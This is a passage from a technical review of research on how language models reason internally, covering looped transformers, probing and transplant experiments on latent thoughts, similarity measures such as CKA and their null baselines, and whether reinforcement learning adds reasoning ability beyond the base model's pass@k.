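| Rec-OLMo | 14 | Mostly in loop 1 |
| LoopUS | 28 | 33% in loop 1, 96% by loop 2 |
| Huginn | 8 | 33% in loop 1, 90% by loops 8 to 11 |

Huginn has run 36 layers by its eighth loop and 48 by its eleventh, so measured in layers, it does not settle much later than Ouro. A 48-layer block may also complete several reasoning steps in a single loop, and a count of changes between loops would miss them. The number of layers isn't the whole explanation, since LoopUS usually needs a second loop and Rec-OLMo does not, although Rec-OLMo's first loop has half as many layers.

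The average number of times the models' top prediction changed per token rose or fell by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition math problems. This suggests that the loops mostly refine existing predictions, even on harder problems, although easy tokens dominate this average too.

The same study found some evidence that loops after the first do new work. Olszowiec and colleagues gave the models passages that stated an answer, then measured the last prompt token's attention to that answer. In the first loop, no model attended to the answer more than it would have with evenly spread attention. In Ouro-1.4B, this attention then rose sixteenfold within two loops, so the model seems to look up the answer after the first loop.

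Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, examined individual prompts more closely. Whereas the logit lens applies the output matrix W directly to a middle state, the Jacobian lens first estimates how that state affects a later one:

J = average of ∂h_later / ∂h_now
reading = W J h_now

The derivative measures the effect of a small change in the current state, and Wang and Reid averaged it over 1,000 passages. They fitted separate lenses for the ends of different loops because a single lens targeting the final output could not recover concepts from earlier loops in Ouro.

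On ordinary text, the top choice after Ouro's third loop matched the final one for 92% of tokens. But the loop at which the answer appeared depended on the question:

| Prompt | What Wang and Reid could read in Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|
| The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands | Paris after loop 1, then no change |
| The currency of the country shaped like a boot | Boots and shoes in loop 1, Italy from loop 2 |
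| 47 + 38 | "Eighty" after loop 2, the full answer settled only in loop 4 |

These readings look more like successive steps than one guess growing stronger. For the currency question, the intermediate result, Italy, appears only after the literal content of the prompt. However, the prompts are few and hand-picked, and a reading alone does not show that the answer depended on Italy appearing in loop 2.

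Ouro's loops also repeat some work. Once the concept of Italy appears, each loop turns its result into a state from which the output layer can predict a token, and the next loop rebuilds the concept from that state rather than carrying the same vector forward. Wang and Reid found that when they removed or inserted a concept in only one loop, later loops tended to restore the original, so they had to maintain the change through every remaining loop.

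Wang and Reid found little sign of a long chain of steps in Huginn. For "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Tokyo was readable by the second or third loop and stayed readable through all 16. Huginn receives the processed prompt again on every loop, so they tested whether the answer persisted in the hidden state or came from the prompt each time.

The first test on Huginn removed the prompt input from a late loop onwards. The answer had typically ranked 11th among all possible tokens, but it fell to 2,749th on the next loop and then to chance level. The drop could be damage from running the model in an unfamiliar condition, since Huginn was never trained without the prompt input.

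The second test avoids this problem by substituting the processed version of a prompt that differed from the original by one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when the substitution began after loop 12. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one came close to the top within about four.

On these short factual questions, Huginn therefore seems to recompute its answer from the prompt instead of adding a step on every loop. A few loops are enough to produce the whole answer. This is consistent with its loss curve, where the first four loops account for about three-quarters of the improvement.

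### Small models that take about one hop per loop

Sesodia and colleagues found much clearer steps in models trained to follow links around a cycle. They knew every intermediate item, so they could check when each one appeared, even though training scored only the output after the last loop. Each model had 16 items to track and used one of three designs, all of which ran 32 layers in total.

For each layer and each hop, they trained a probe to identify the item the walk should have reached. They counted an item as readable once the probe's accuracy exceeded that of a control probe, trained on shuffled labels, by at least 0.5. The table shows the results for eight-hop questions.

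| Layers × loops | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, finished by loop 12 |
| 4 × 8 | Roughly one hop per loop in all three runs, with a slow first hop and a later loop that makes two |
| 8 × 4 | Several hops per loop, finished by loop 4 |

In the third 2 × 16 run, the answer appeared by loop 10, but the probes never detected the items at hops 2 to 7. That model may have used another method or stored those items in a form a simple probe cannot read. The table also leaves out runs that scored below 95% on these questions.

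Having 32 layers did not by itself produce the steps. An ordinary 32-layer model also solved the task when trained at a lower learning rate, but the probes found no item beyond the starting one in its first 25 layers. On four-hop questions, the intermediate items and the answer all became readable between layers 26 and 30. Models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore distribute the calculation across their layers very differently.

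To check that the model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues copied them at the last prompt position and the first answer digit from a run with the same links but a different starting item, then let the remaining loops finish. In two of three runs, copying after the second loop was enough to make every answer match the other starting item. In the third, the states had to be copied after the sixth loop.

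This confirms that the copied states determine the answer. However, as with Coconut's thoughts, the states could hold the starting item or the final answer instead of the current position in the walk.

A stricter test copies in a state from a prompt with different links. If the state holds the current item, the model should continue from that item along the links in its own prompt and reach an item that answers neither original question. This happened in only one of five 4 × 8 runs and in none of the 2 × 16 runs. The copied states may also contain other information about the original links, which would disrupt the remaining steps. The probes and the simpler transplant still support the view that the model calculates step by step, but the evidence that each loop applies a reusable rule is weaker.

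The walks are also short, with at most eight steps on a cycle of 16 items. When Sesodia and colleagues used 32 items, the looped model learned the first six hops in one of three runs and at most one hop in the others.

Zhou and colleagues have the strongest causal evidence that loops can do new work. Their models simulate a small machine that changes state as it reads a series of symbols. The prompt gives the machine's rules and then the symbols, and the model must work out the state after each symbol. The model applies the same two layers on every loop, and its answer for the state after symbol k first becomes correct at loop k.

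Zhou and colleagues took pairs of inputs with the same rules but different opening symbols. At loop 8, they copied the hidden vector at position 8 from the first input's run into the second's. If the model uses that vector to continue the calculation, all later positions in the second run should follow the first input's states. They did in all 237 usable pairs, for all 24 later positions, in each of ten models. The later positions still had to process their own symbols, so the vector could not simply have contained a finished answer for each of them.

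### How the task and the training could explain the difference

These small models learned tasks in which every example has a definite result at each step, and their training covered every number of steps up to the maximum. Ordinary text rarely requires such a sequence of results. For most tokens, the best way to reduce the loss is probably to make a good guess early and improve it. Sesodia and colleagues do not claim that their step-by-step pattern would appear without these training conditions.

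The benefit of looping varies even among tasks with several parts. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) reports that a looped version of OLMo-2-1B got 26.5% of requests with several parallel tool calls right, compared with 14.5% for the ordinary version, but did slightly worse on simple requests. A looped Llama improved on both kinds of request. Parallel calls do not depend on each other's results, so the gain need not come from serial steps. Rauba and colleagues found that, with the same number of block applications, a model with distinct layers got 80% of the characters right on addition and a looped one got 66%, so shared weights do not guarantee that a model will learn a step-by-step procedure well.

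The training objective can also favour early answers. Ouro's training scores the prediction after every loop, which rewards the model for having the next token ready after loop 1. Huginn is trained with a random number of loops, which rewards it for reaching an answer early and keeping it. Sesodia and colleagues' models had a fixed number of loops and training scored only the last one, so the hidden state could hold intermediate items until then. This explanation fits the results, but the models also differ in size, architecture and data.

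Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of training directly by changing which answers the loss covered:

| What the training scores | Correct at loop 32 | Correct at loop 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the last position | 100% | 22.3% |
| One random position per example | 100% | 99.8% |

Whether a model's answers persist through extra loops is a poor guide to whether its loops compute in steps, because persistence can depend on which positions are scored in training. If training scores only the last position, the model must have the result for symbol k right at loop k in examples of length k, but it doesn't have to keep that result right in later loops. If training scores a random position, the model must keep earlier results until the last loop. Both kinds of model compute one new position per loop, but only the second would look stable when run for extra loops.

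Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a position still needs updating after its answer becomes readable. They froze each position's hidden vector at the loop where its answer first became readable, while the other positions continued to update. In the models that kept 99.8% of their answers, accuracy on the last position fell from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing two loops later restored it to 99.8%. The predictions were already correct when the vectors were frozen, so the later updates must have prepared the states for use by other positions.

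In the models trained only on the last position, the third position was the first to fail. Its only abnormal input at that point came from the first position, which had missed one update after its answer was already readable. This lowered the third position's accuracy to 68%.

This result weakens the case that later loops are redundant when a token's top choice settles early. Even if the choice settles in Ouro's first loop, later loops may still change the token's hidden state in ways that later tokens need. A tester could freeze each token's state at the loop where its top choice settles and see whether the rest of the answer changes. Freezing the states two loops later, as Zhou and colleagues did, would show whether the updates in between matter.

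## Comparing the internal states of the component and the base model

Recording and comparing hidden states takes less work than interventions, which need many runs and careful controls. Many claims about latent reasoning are based on such comparisons, but the comparisons are easy to misread, partly because some of the best-known measures don't include the base model.

### Whether the latents differ from one another

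To find out whether the coprocessor's latent vectors serve different functions, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the coprocessor's last hidden layer in their jointly trained system over a set of problems. This gives a cloud of points for each latent position, with one point per problem.

Cross-capture measures whether two clouds vary in the same directions. For latent i, they found the smallest set of directions that accounts for 97% of the cloud's variance. If Pᵢ projects onto those directions and Xⱼ holds the centred states of latent j, then

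H(i, j) = ‖XⱼPᵢ‖² / ‖Xⱼ‖²

is the share of latent j's variance that lies in latent i's main directions. The average over all pairs of different latents is 1 if they overlap completely and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

The silhouette score measures whether the clouds occupy separate places. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cloud, and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other cloud:

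s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all points is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clouds and around zero or below when the clouds mix.

Suppose there are two problems and each latent has two dimensions. Each latent's cloud then has two points. If latent 1's points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), it varies only horizontally.

| Points of latent 2 | Cross-capture | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | −0.50 |
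| (−1, 10) and (1, 10) | 1 | 0.80 |
| (0, −1) and (0, 1) | 0 | −0.29 |
| (10, −1) and (10, 1) | 0 | 0.80 |

The two measures can disagree because centring removes each cloud's location. In the second row, the clouds are far apart but vary along the same line.

Coda-Forno and colleagues got these values on GPT-2:

| Training | Average cross-capture | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale pretraining | 0.987 | −0.169 |
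| GSM8K with the staged curriculum | 0.914 | 0.019 |
| Countdown with four numbers | 0.938 | 0.453 |

After pretraining, the latents varied in almost the same directions and their clouds of points overlapped. On Countdown, the clouds were fairly separate but still varied in similar directions, as in the second row of the example. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the latents are largely redundant and that adding more mostly amplifies confidence.

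Each latent's main directions took up only about 2, 161 and 60 of the 768 dimensions, in the order of the table, so the high overlap is not simply a result of their filling the whole space. Subspaces of those sizes would capture about 0.3%, 21% and 8% of the variance if it were spread evenly, but two directions hold 97% of it after pretraining. Those may be directions in which nearly every hidden state of the network varies. A better null comparison would apply cross-capture to GPT-2's ordinary hidden states at neighbouring positions. If they also overlap by 0.98, the coprocessor's latents are no more redundant than those states.

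The GSM8K silhouette score of 0.019 may be a mistake. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe the change from −0.05 without the curriculum to 0.019 with it as a qualitative shift, which coincided with a large gain in accuracy. But 11 of the 12 latents have negative scores, and the average of all 12 is about −0.03. If every latent has one point per problem, the overall score should equal that average, as it does for Countdown. The twelfth latent's score is also 0.019.

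Latent thoughts can also form separate clusters without each doing a different part of the calculation. Aswal and colleagues split the variance of latent thoughts into a part that depends on the step, a part that depends on the problem, and a remainder. In GPT-2 Coconut with the mixed curriculum, the step alone accounted for 99.1% of the variance on the graph task and the problem for 0.4%. The thoughts formed almost perfectly separate clusters, but the separation mostly reflected which step each thought came from rather than any part of a calculation.

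### Forcing the latents apart

To test whether redundancy was holding the coprocessor back, Coda-Forno and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × average of cos²(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The average covers all pairs of different latents zᵢ and zⱼ for the same problem, and it is smallest when the latents are at right angles to each other. The table shows the effect on four-number Countdown with 16 latents.

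| Penalty strength λ | Average cross-capture | Silhouette | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.938 | 0.453 | 51.1% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 62.6% |

With the strong penalty, accuracy also kept rising as the number of latents grew, whereas without it accuracy fell when the number increased from 8 to 16. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as confirmation that the coprocessor can perform structured reasoning if the latents are kept from collapsing into one another.

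The result is good evidence that the penalty helps on Countdown, but weaker evidence about reasoning. With the penalty, the system started more slowly but kept improving, whereas accuracy levelled off early without it. No control applied the same penalty to the soft-embedding model, which has no coprocessor. If that model gained as much, the penalty would probably be helping training in general. The latents also remained far from independent. Their cross-capture was 0.55, so on average over half of a latent's variance still lay in another latent's main directions.

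The gain did not carry over to other training setups. In large-scale pretraining, stronger penalties made text prediction worse. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed around 30.4% (± 1.4 points), with no systematic gain. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the curriculum already groups latents into blocks, one for each reasoning step, and that pushing every pair of latents apart may conflict with this grouping.

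These measures compare latents only with one another, so they don't test whether the latents contain anything the fast pass hadn't computed. Sixteen different latents could each copy something from the fast pass, while a value the fast pass never reached, such as 17, could appear identically in all sixteen.

### Comparisons that include the base model

To compare the component with the base model, a tester has to run both on the same problems and record the states of each. One common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

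CKA(Z, B) = ‖ZᵀB‖² / (‖ZᵀZ‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

Each row of Z is the component's centred state for one problem, and the matching row of B is the base model's. CKA is high when problems with similar states in one network also have similar states in the other. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of states does not change CKA, so it can compare networks that use different coordinates.

CKA can be high by chance. For unrelated random states spread evenly over d dimensions, its expected value with N problems is roughly d / (N + d). With GPT-2's 768 dimensions, that is 0.88 for 100 problems and still 0.37 for the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. To estimate the chance level, the tester should shuffle the problems in one set and recompute the score many times. Two networks that read the same prompts will also share some similarity whatever they compute, so the tester should also compare the component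 with a soft-embedding or pause-token model.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare latent thoughts with the states of a model writing out its reasoning, not with a fast pass. They averaged small groups of latents matched to written steps by a rule of thumb. They call the resulting scores strong but give no baseline for them.

Chang and colleagues also trained a linear map to turn each averaged latent into the state at the end of the matching written step. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 over the unchanged latents. However, a map can get a high cosine by sending every latent close to the average written-step state, so they should also have used that average as a baseline. In their intervention tests, removing all the latents changed only 10.7% of answers, so latents can resemble written reasoning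 without having much effect on the answer.

Another comparison projects the component's states onto the base model's main directions:

share = ‖ZP‖² / ‖Z‖²

Here P projects onto the directions that hold most of the variance in the fast pass. This is cross-capture with the base model in place of another latent. If only a low share of the component's variance lies in these directions, the component varies mostly in directions in which the fast pass hardly varies.

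The basic null comparison is a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Aswal and colleagues used this control when they compared two ways of finding the influential directions in Coconut's thoughts, one based on the correct answer and one on the model's own answer. On arithmetic with GPT-2, the alignment between the two sets of directions was 0.68, compared with 0.15 for random subspaces. On the graph task, where the subspaces were much smaller, the random value was 0.01, so no single threshold works for every task.

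Random directions are too weak a baseline for the projection, because hidden states tend to share a few dominant directions. The tester should also project the base model's own states from other positions for comparison. If the coprocessor started as a copy of the base model, its states may share directions with the base model's because it inherited them. Projecting the states of an untrained copy would measure this inherited overlap.

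The most direct comparison is to test whether a simple map can predict the component's states from those of the fast pass. The tester fits the map on some problems and measures R², the share of variance it predicts, on new ones. An R² close to 1 suggests that the component mostly reformats information the fast pass already contained.

Aswal and colleagues fitted maps of this kind from earlier thoughts to the next one and compared them with useful baselines, which included always predicting the average thought and copying the previous thought. On the graph task with GPT-2, copying did about as well as any fitted map for Coconut, CODI and pause-as-thought. Without the copying baseline, readers could have mistaken a high R² for evidence of an orderly series of steps when the thoughts were barely changing. On arithmetic, the fitted maps did clearly better than copying for Coconut and CODI. On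 Llama-3.2-1B, however, Coconut's thoughts hardly changed even on arithmetic.

A map from the base model needs a further control because the map can do part of the calculation itself. Suppose the fast pass stores 9 and 8 separately and the component stores 17. A linear map can add, so it would predict the 17 perfectly although the fast pass never computed it. A linear map can also approximate multiplication. For two random digits from 1 to 9, a linear function of the digits explains 88% of the variance in their product. The tester should therefore fit the same kind of map from the numbers in the question to the component's states, and count only what the base model's states predict beyond that. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network makes the problem worse because the network can compute more.

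A low R² is not conclusive either, because the fast pass may hold the result at a layer or position the tester left out, or in a form a linear map cannot use. The comparison should therefore include several layers and every position where the result could be stored.

### When geometry and computation come apart

All three comparisons can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the fast pass adds two numbers and stores the sum n as the state (n, 0). The table below gives three possible component states and the scores they would get over many problems.

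| Component state | What the component did | Share in base directions | CKA | R² from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, n) | Moved the sum to the other coordinate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (n, m) | Copied the sum beside an unrelated number m | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| (2n, 0) | Doubled the sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, m varies three times as widely as n, so m accounts for most of the variance. Only the third component did any new arithmetic. For (9 + 8) × 2, it turned 17 into 34. It still looks identical to the base model on every measure, because doubling only stretches the cloud of states.

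The first component changed the geometry but not the calculation. If later weights read the second coordinate instead of the first, the system's answers stay the same. The second component also still holds the sum, and a later layer could read it without being affected by m. A tester who treated low similarity as a sign of new computation would wrongly conclude that the copying components compute something new, and would miss the component that doubled the sum.

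Real networks probably store numbers in more complicated ways, but geometric patterns have been unreliable signs of influence there too. On GPT-2, Aswal and colleagues found that the influential directions were more stable from step to step on the graph task, where Coconut's thoughts had little effect on the answer, than on arithmetic, where the thoughts mattered more. The alignment between neighbouring steps was 0.97 on the graph task and 0.51 on arithmetic. But the pattern did not hold on Llama-3.2-1B, where the alignment on arithmetic was 0.93 even though removing the thoughts reduced Coconut's accuracy by 21 points.

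### Search and scratchpad patterns in the controls

Other researchers look for the content of a reasoning process in the states. Hao and colleagues claimed that Coconut performs a breadth-first search, based on an experiment in which they stopped it after k thoughts, began its answer with "Every", and measured the probability of each category k links from the start. Early thoughts spread the probability over several candidates, and later ones concentrated it on those that led to the target.

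Hao and colleagues illustrated this with individual examples. Aswal and colleagues measured it across the test set and in models without Coconut's training or feedback. The table shows how often the most probable candidate was correct for GPT-2.

| Thoughts so far | Coconut | Pause-as-thought | Coconut with a mixed curriculum | Written reasoning | GPT-2 without task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
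| 1 | 65.1% | 64.9% | 90.7% | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 71.6% | 89.1% | 70.8% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 65.1% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 57.7% |

The spread over the candidates can narrow without hidden-state feedback. On a scale where 1 means an even spread, it fell from 0.51 to 0.13 for pause-as-thought, which lacks this feedback, compared with 0.47 to 0.14 for Coconut.

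GPT-2 without task training solves only 2.4% of the graph questions, but after one thought it preferred a correct candidate slightly more often than Coconut did. It gave almost no probability to any candidate, so its ranking depends on tiny differences, perhaps from a surface cue. A tester should report the candidates' total probability alongside their ranking.

The pattern is hard to study at greater depths because few graphs are deep enough. The last row of the table uses 182 graphs, and only 26 were left at the next depth. On Llama-3.2-1B, pause-as-thought again reproduced Coconut's pattern. The mixed curriculum reversed the pattern on GPT-2 but not on Llama, so the curriculum's effect also varies between models.

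Aswal and colleagues ran a similar check on the scratchpad claim about CODI. They decoded the thoughts with the logit lens and counted a hit when a decoded token matched an intermediate result from the reference solution. They also inserted thought positions into the models trained on written reasoning and the models not trained on the task, neither of which had learned to use them.

| Model | GPT-2 hits | GPT-2 accuracy | Llama hits | Llama accuracy |
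|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |
| Pause-as-thought | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Coconut with a mixed curriculum | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| No task training | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |

The hit rate does not track accuracy. On Llama, the model without task training had as many hits as CODI, and the mixed-curriculum model had the fewest hits but the highest accuracy of the models with thoughts.

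On GPT-2, CODI's hit rate alternated between over 70% at one thought and under 1% at the next. The written-reasoning model also alternated, with 51.6%, 7.1%, 40.6% and 10.3% at the first four positions, so alternation doesn't by itself show that CODI stores a result, computes, and stores again. CODI's strict alternation disappeared on Llama.

Aswal and colleagues also cite the declining match between the order of the thoughts and the order of the written steps as evidence against a scratchpad, but this evidence is weaker than the controls. For CODI, the match fell from 63.9% to 0.2% over seven decoded states, but few GSM8K problems have seven steps, so later thoughts often have no step to match. And if CODI stores a result only at every other thought, its second result would appear at the third thought and count as a miss.

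The control results show that decodable intermediate values aren't evidence for feedback in particular, but both kinds of model may still use those values. A pause-token model, for example, may compute 17 in parallel and hold it at a pause position, much as Brauer and colleagues found with filler tokens.

### What decoding adds after a causal test

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded latent thoughts only on GSM8K, where early stopping had shown that the models needed them. They took the ten most probable tokens for each thought, then worked backwards from the answer to check whether the numbers needed for each step of a correct solution appeared at earlier positions.

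For Coconut on GPT-2, the reference solution was found for 54% of correctly answered problems. This rose to 65% when other valid solutions were accepted, and to 93% when numbers could also come from the question. For the other three models, the rate was 65% to 71% when numbers could come from the question, but only 8% to 17% when they could not. Those models seem to store results in their thoughts, but not the numbers given in the question.

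As a null comparison, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists of ten tokens rarely contain an arbitrary solution by chance. The comparison is still rather easy to pass, because the right solution ends in the answer the model has just given, while a solution to another problem usually ends in a different answer. When numbers from the question count, a one-step problem passes whenever the answer is right. A stricter control would use wrong solutions that end in the same answer.

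They also developed a method that does not need a known solution. It treats the top whole number decoded at each thought as a result and looks for earlier numbers that could produce it. It then changes one of those numbers in the prompt and checks whether the decoded result changes as expected. For 9 + 8, changing the 8 to 6 should change the decoded 17 to 15. On 460 suitable problems, the method found a full solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when at least one of three such checks had to succeed at each step, and for 67% when all three had to. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a missing solution suggests that an answer may be wrong.

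These checks change the prompt without directly editing the thought. They show that the decoded number changes with the problem, but the model could still compute its answer elsewhere. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore do not claim that the models use the decoded solutions.

Decoding is most useful when combined with interventions. A transplant can show that a thought affects the answer, but not what the thought contains. If one of the six thoughts decodes to 17, the tester knows which thought to change and which value to look for. The tester should also decode the fast pass the same way, in case 17 was already readable there early enough for that pass to double it.

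A failure to decode anything is less informative than a success. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that their models may be readable because they learned from written solutions, and that components without such training may not be. A coprocessor trained only to predict text could store the number 17 in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. By intervening on that state, a tester could still detect that the answer depended on it, even without knowing what it held.

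## Testing written reasoning against what the base model can already do

A tester can read a written chain of reasoning without the decoding that latent thoughts require. But the tester can't tell from reading it how much of the work the base model could already do, or whether the answer depended on the written steps.

Unlike their base models, current reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before answering and have had further training in how to write one. To separate the effects of these two differences, a tester can compare the base model answering directly, the base model told to write out its steps, and the trained model. If the training improves performance, the trained model must outperform the base model told to write out its steps.

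Developers mostly train these models by reinforcement learning (RL) or distillation. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. In distillation, the model learns to imitate solutions that a stronger model wrote. RL mostly strengthens what the model already writes occasionally, so it may mainly teach the model when to use operations it already has, while distillation can show it operations it would never have tried.

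### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. If a base model reasons nearly as well once something tells it which kind of step to take next, it probably had the operations already and lacked the timing. The method has four steps:

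1. Find the kinds of reasoning step. Venhoff and colleagues recorded a reasoning model's hidden states on 12,102 exam questions and averaged them over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each average from at most three entries in a learned dictionary. The dictionaries they chose had only 5 to 15 entries, so each entry came to represent a broad category of sentence. Another language model named the categories from examples, with labels such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declaration".

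2. Build a steering vector for each category. A steering vector is a direction that a tester adds to a model's hidden state to induce a behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues ran the base model over the reasoning model's solutions and marked every token where the base model would have written something else. The autoencoder assigned each of these places a category c. Training then found the vector v_c that best moved the base model towards the token in the solution:

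   new state = h + α(h, c) × v_c

   Here h is the base model's hidden state, and a small network sets the strength α. The base model's own weights stay fixed.

3. Let the reasoning model decide when to steer. Both models read the same text as it grows. If their top choices for the next token agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they differ, the reasoning model's hidden state determines the category, and the steered base model chooses the token.

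4. Measure how much of the gap the hybrid closes:

   share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the RL-trained model 97.2%. The hybrid therefore recovered 26.0 of 27.7 points, or about 94%.

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four RL-trained models. The abstract gives 11% for distillation, which matches the average only if it includes QwQ-32B, a model trained on reasoning demonstrations and then by RL. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%. The clearest comparison uses three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar scores:

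| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Held-out MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Demonstrations, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use existing operations, while distillation changes the operations. Their control experiments support part of this conclusion. On two RL-trained models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and using random vectors of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model.

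The 76% figure is less certain than the contrast between RL and distillation. The base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. That instruction may account for some of the gap, and it might have produced some of the recovery on its own. The comparison lacks a base model given the same instruction. At 32 billion parameters, however, the RL-trained and distilled models have the same base model and the same difference in prompts, so the prompt can't easily explain why their recovery rates differ so much.

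The reasoning model also gives the hybrid more help than the word "when" suggests, because it runs alongside the base model and flags every token where the two disagree. At many of those tokens, the base model may be about to make a mistake, and its second choice may be right. The random vectors show that steering in an arbitrary direction is not enough, but a stricter control would write the base model's second choice at every disagreement.

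The low recovery for distilled models is weaker evidence than the high recovery for RL, because the method may have failed to find vectors that exist, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH500, 82% of the steering went to the category "Problem Restatement". Many of the disagreements there may concern the teacher's phrasing, which would leave little steering for the mathematics. Recovery for RL also fell to between 49% and 60% on the harder benchmarks for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, which leaves about half of what RL taught those models unexplained.

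### Giving the base model many attempts

A simpler test needs no access to hidden states. If the base model can already solve a problem but rarely does, it should succeed given enough attempts. The pass@k score is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. To estimate it, a tester draws n solutions to each problem, with n at least k, and counts the c correct ones:

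pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k solutions picked from the n are all wrong. With four solutions, one of them correct, there are six ways to pick two. Three of those leave out the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results over the course of RL training.

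| Training steps | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Both trends can occur together. Suppose the base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99.7% to 50%.

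Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones. On a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and the RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Distillation, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve, consistent with Venhoff and colleagues' steering results. On MATH500 with 256 attempts, however, versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with six different RL algorithms all scored slightly higher than the base model.

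### When a lucky guess counts as a solution

The larger difficulty is that pass@k rewards guessing. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of being right, then

P(at least one success in 256) = 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ = 99.4%

Given enough attempts, a model that picked one of 50 plausible answers at random would look almost perfect. On the A₅ word problem, which has 60 possible answers, random guessing has a 98.6% chance of finding the right one within 256 attempts. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts on each of the 30 AIME problems, enough for uniform guessing to find the answer to 64% of them on average.

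They checked whether guessing could explain the result. Correct code is hard to guess because it has to pass a set of tests, and the curves crossed there too. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six and four of six. In another check, they removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally get right without writing any steps. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked similar.

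However, it can be hard to judge whether a chain of reasoning is valid. One base-model solution that Yue and colleagues present as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts, and the final answer of 73 is right. The method is sound, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

Two replies from 2025 change how success is measured. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if another language model also judges its reasoning correct. By this measure, an RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model kept high scores on five mathematics benchmarks, even when the judge had to approve the reasoning in every one of several repeated checks. The result depends on the judge, an eight-billion-parameter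 model that might miss errors or prefer the tidier style of a trained model.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) instead proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. In the made-up example, both models score 50% at a threshold of 20%, because each solves only problem A in at least 20% of its attempts. When the threshold rises to 50%, the base model's score drops to zero while the trained model's remains 50%. A tester can plot Cover@τ across all thresholds to see which model is ahead at each level of reliability.

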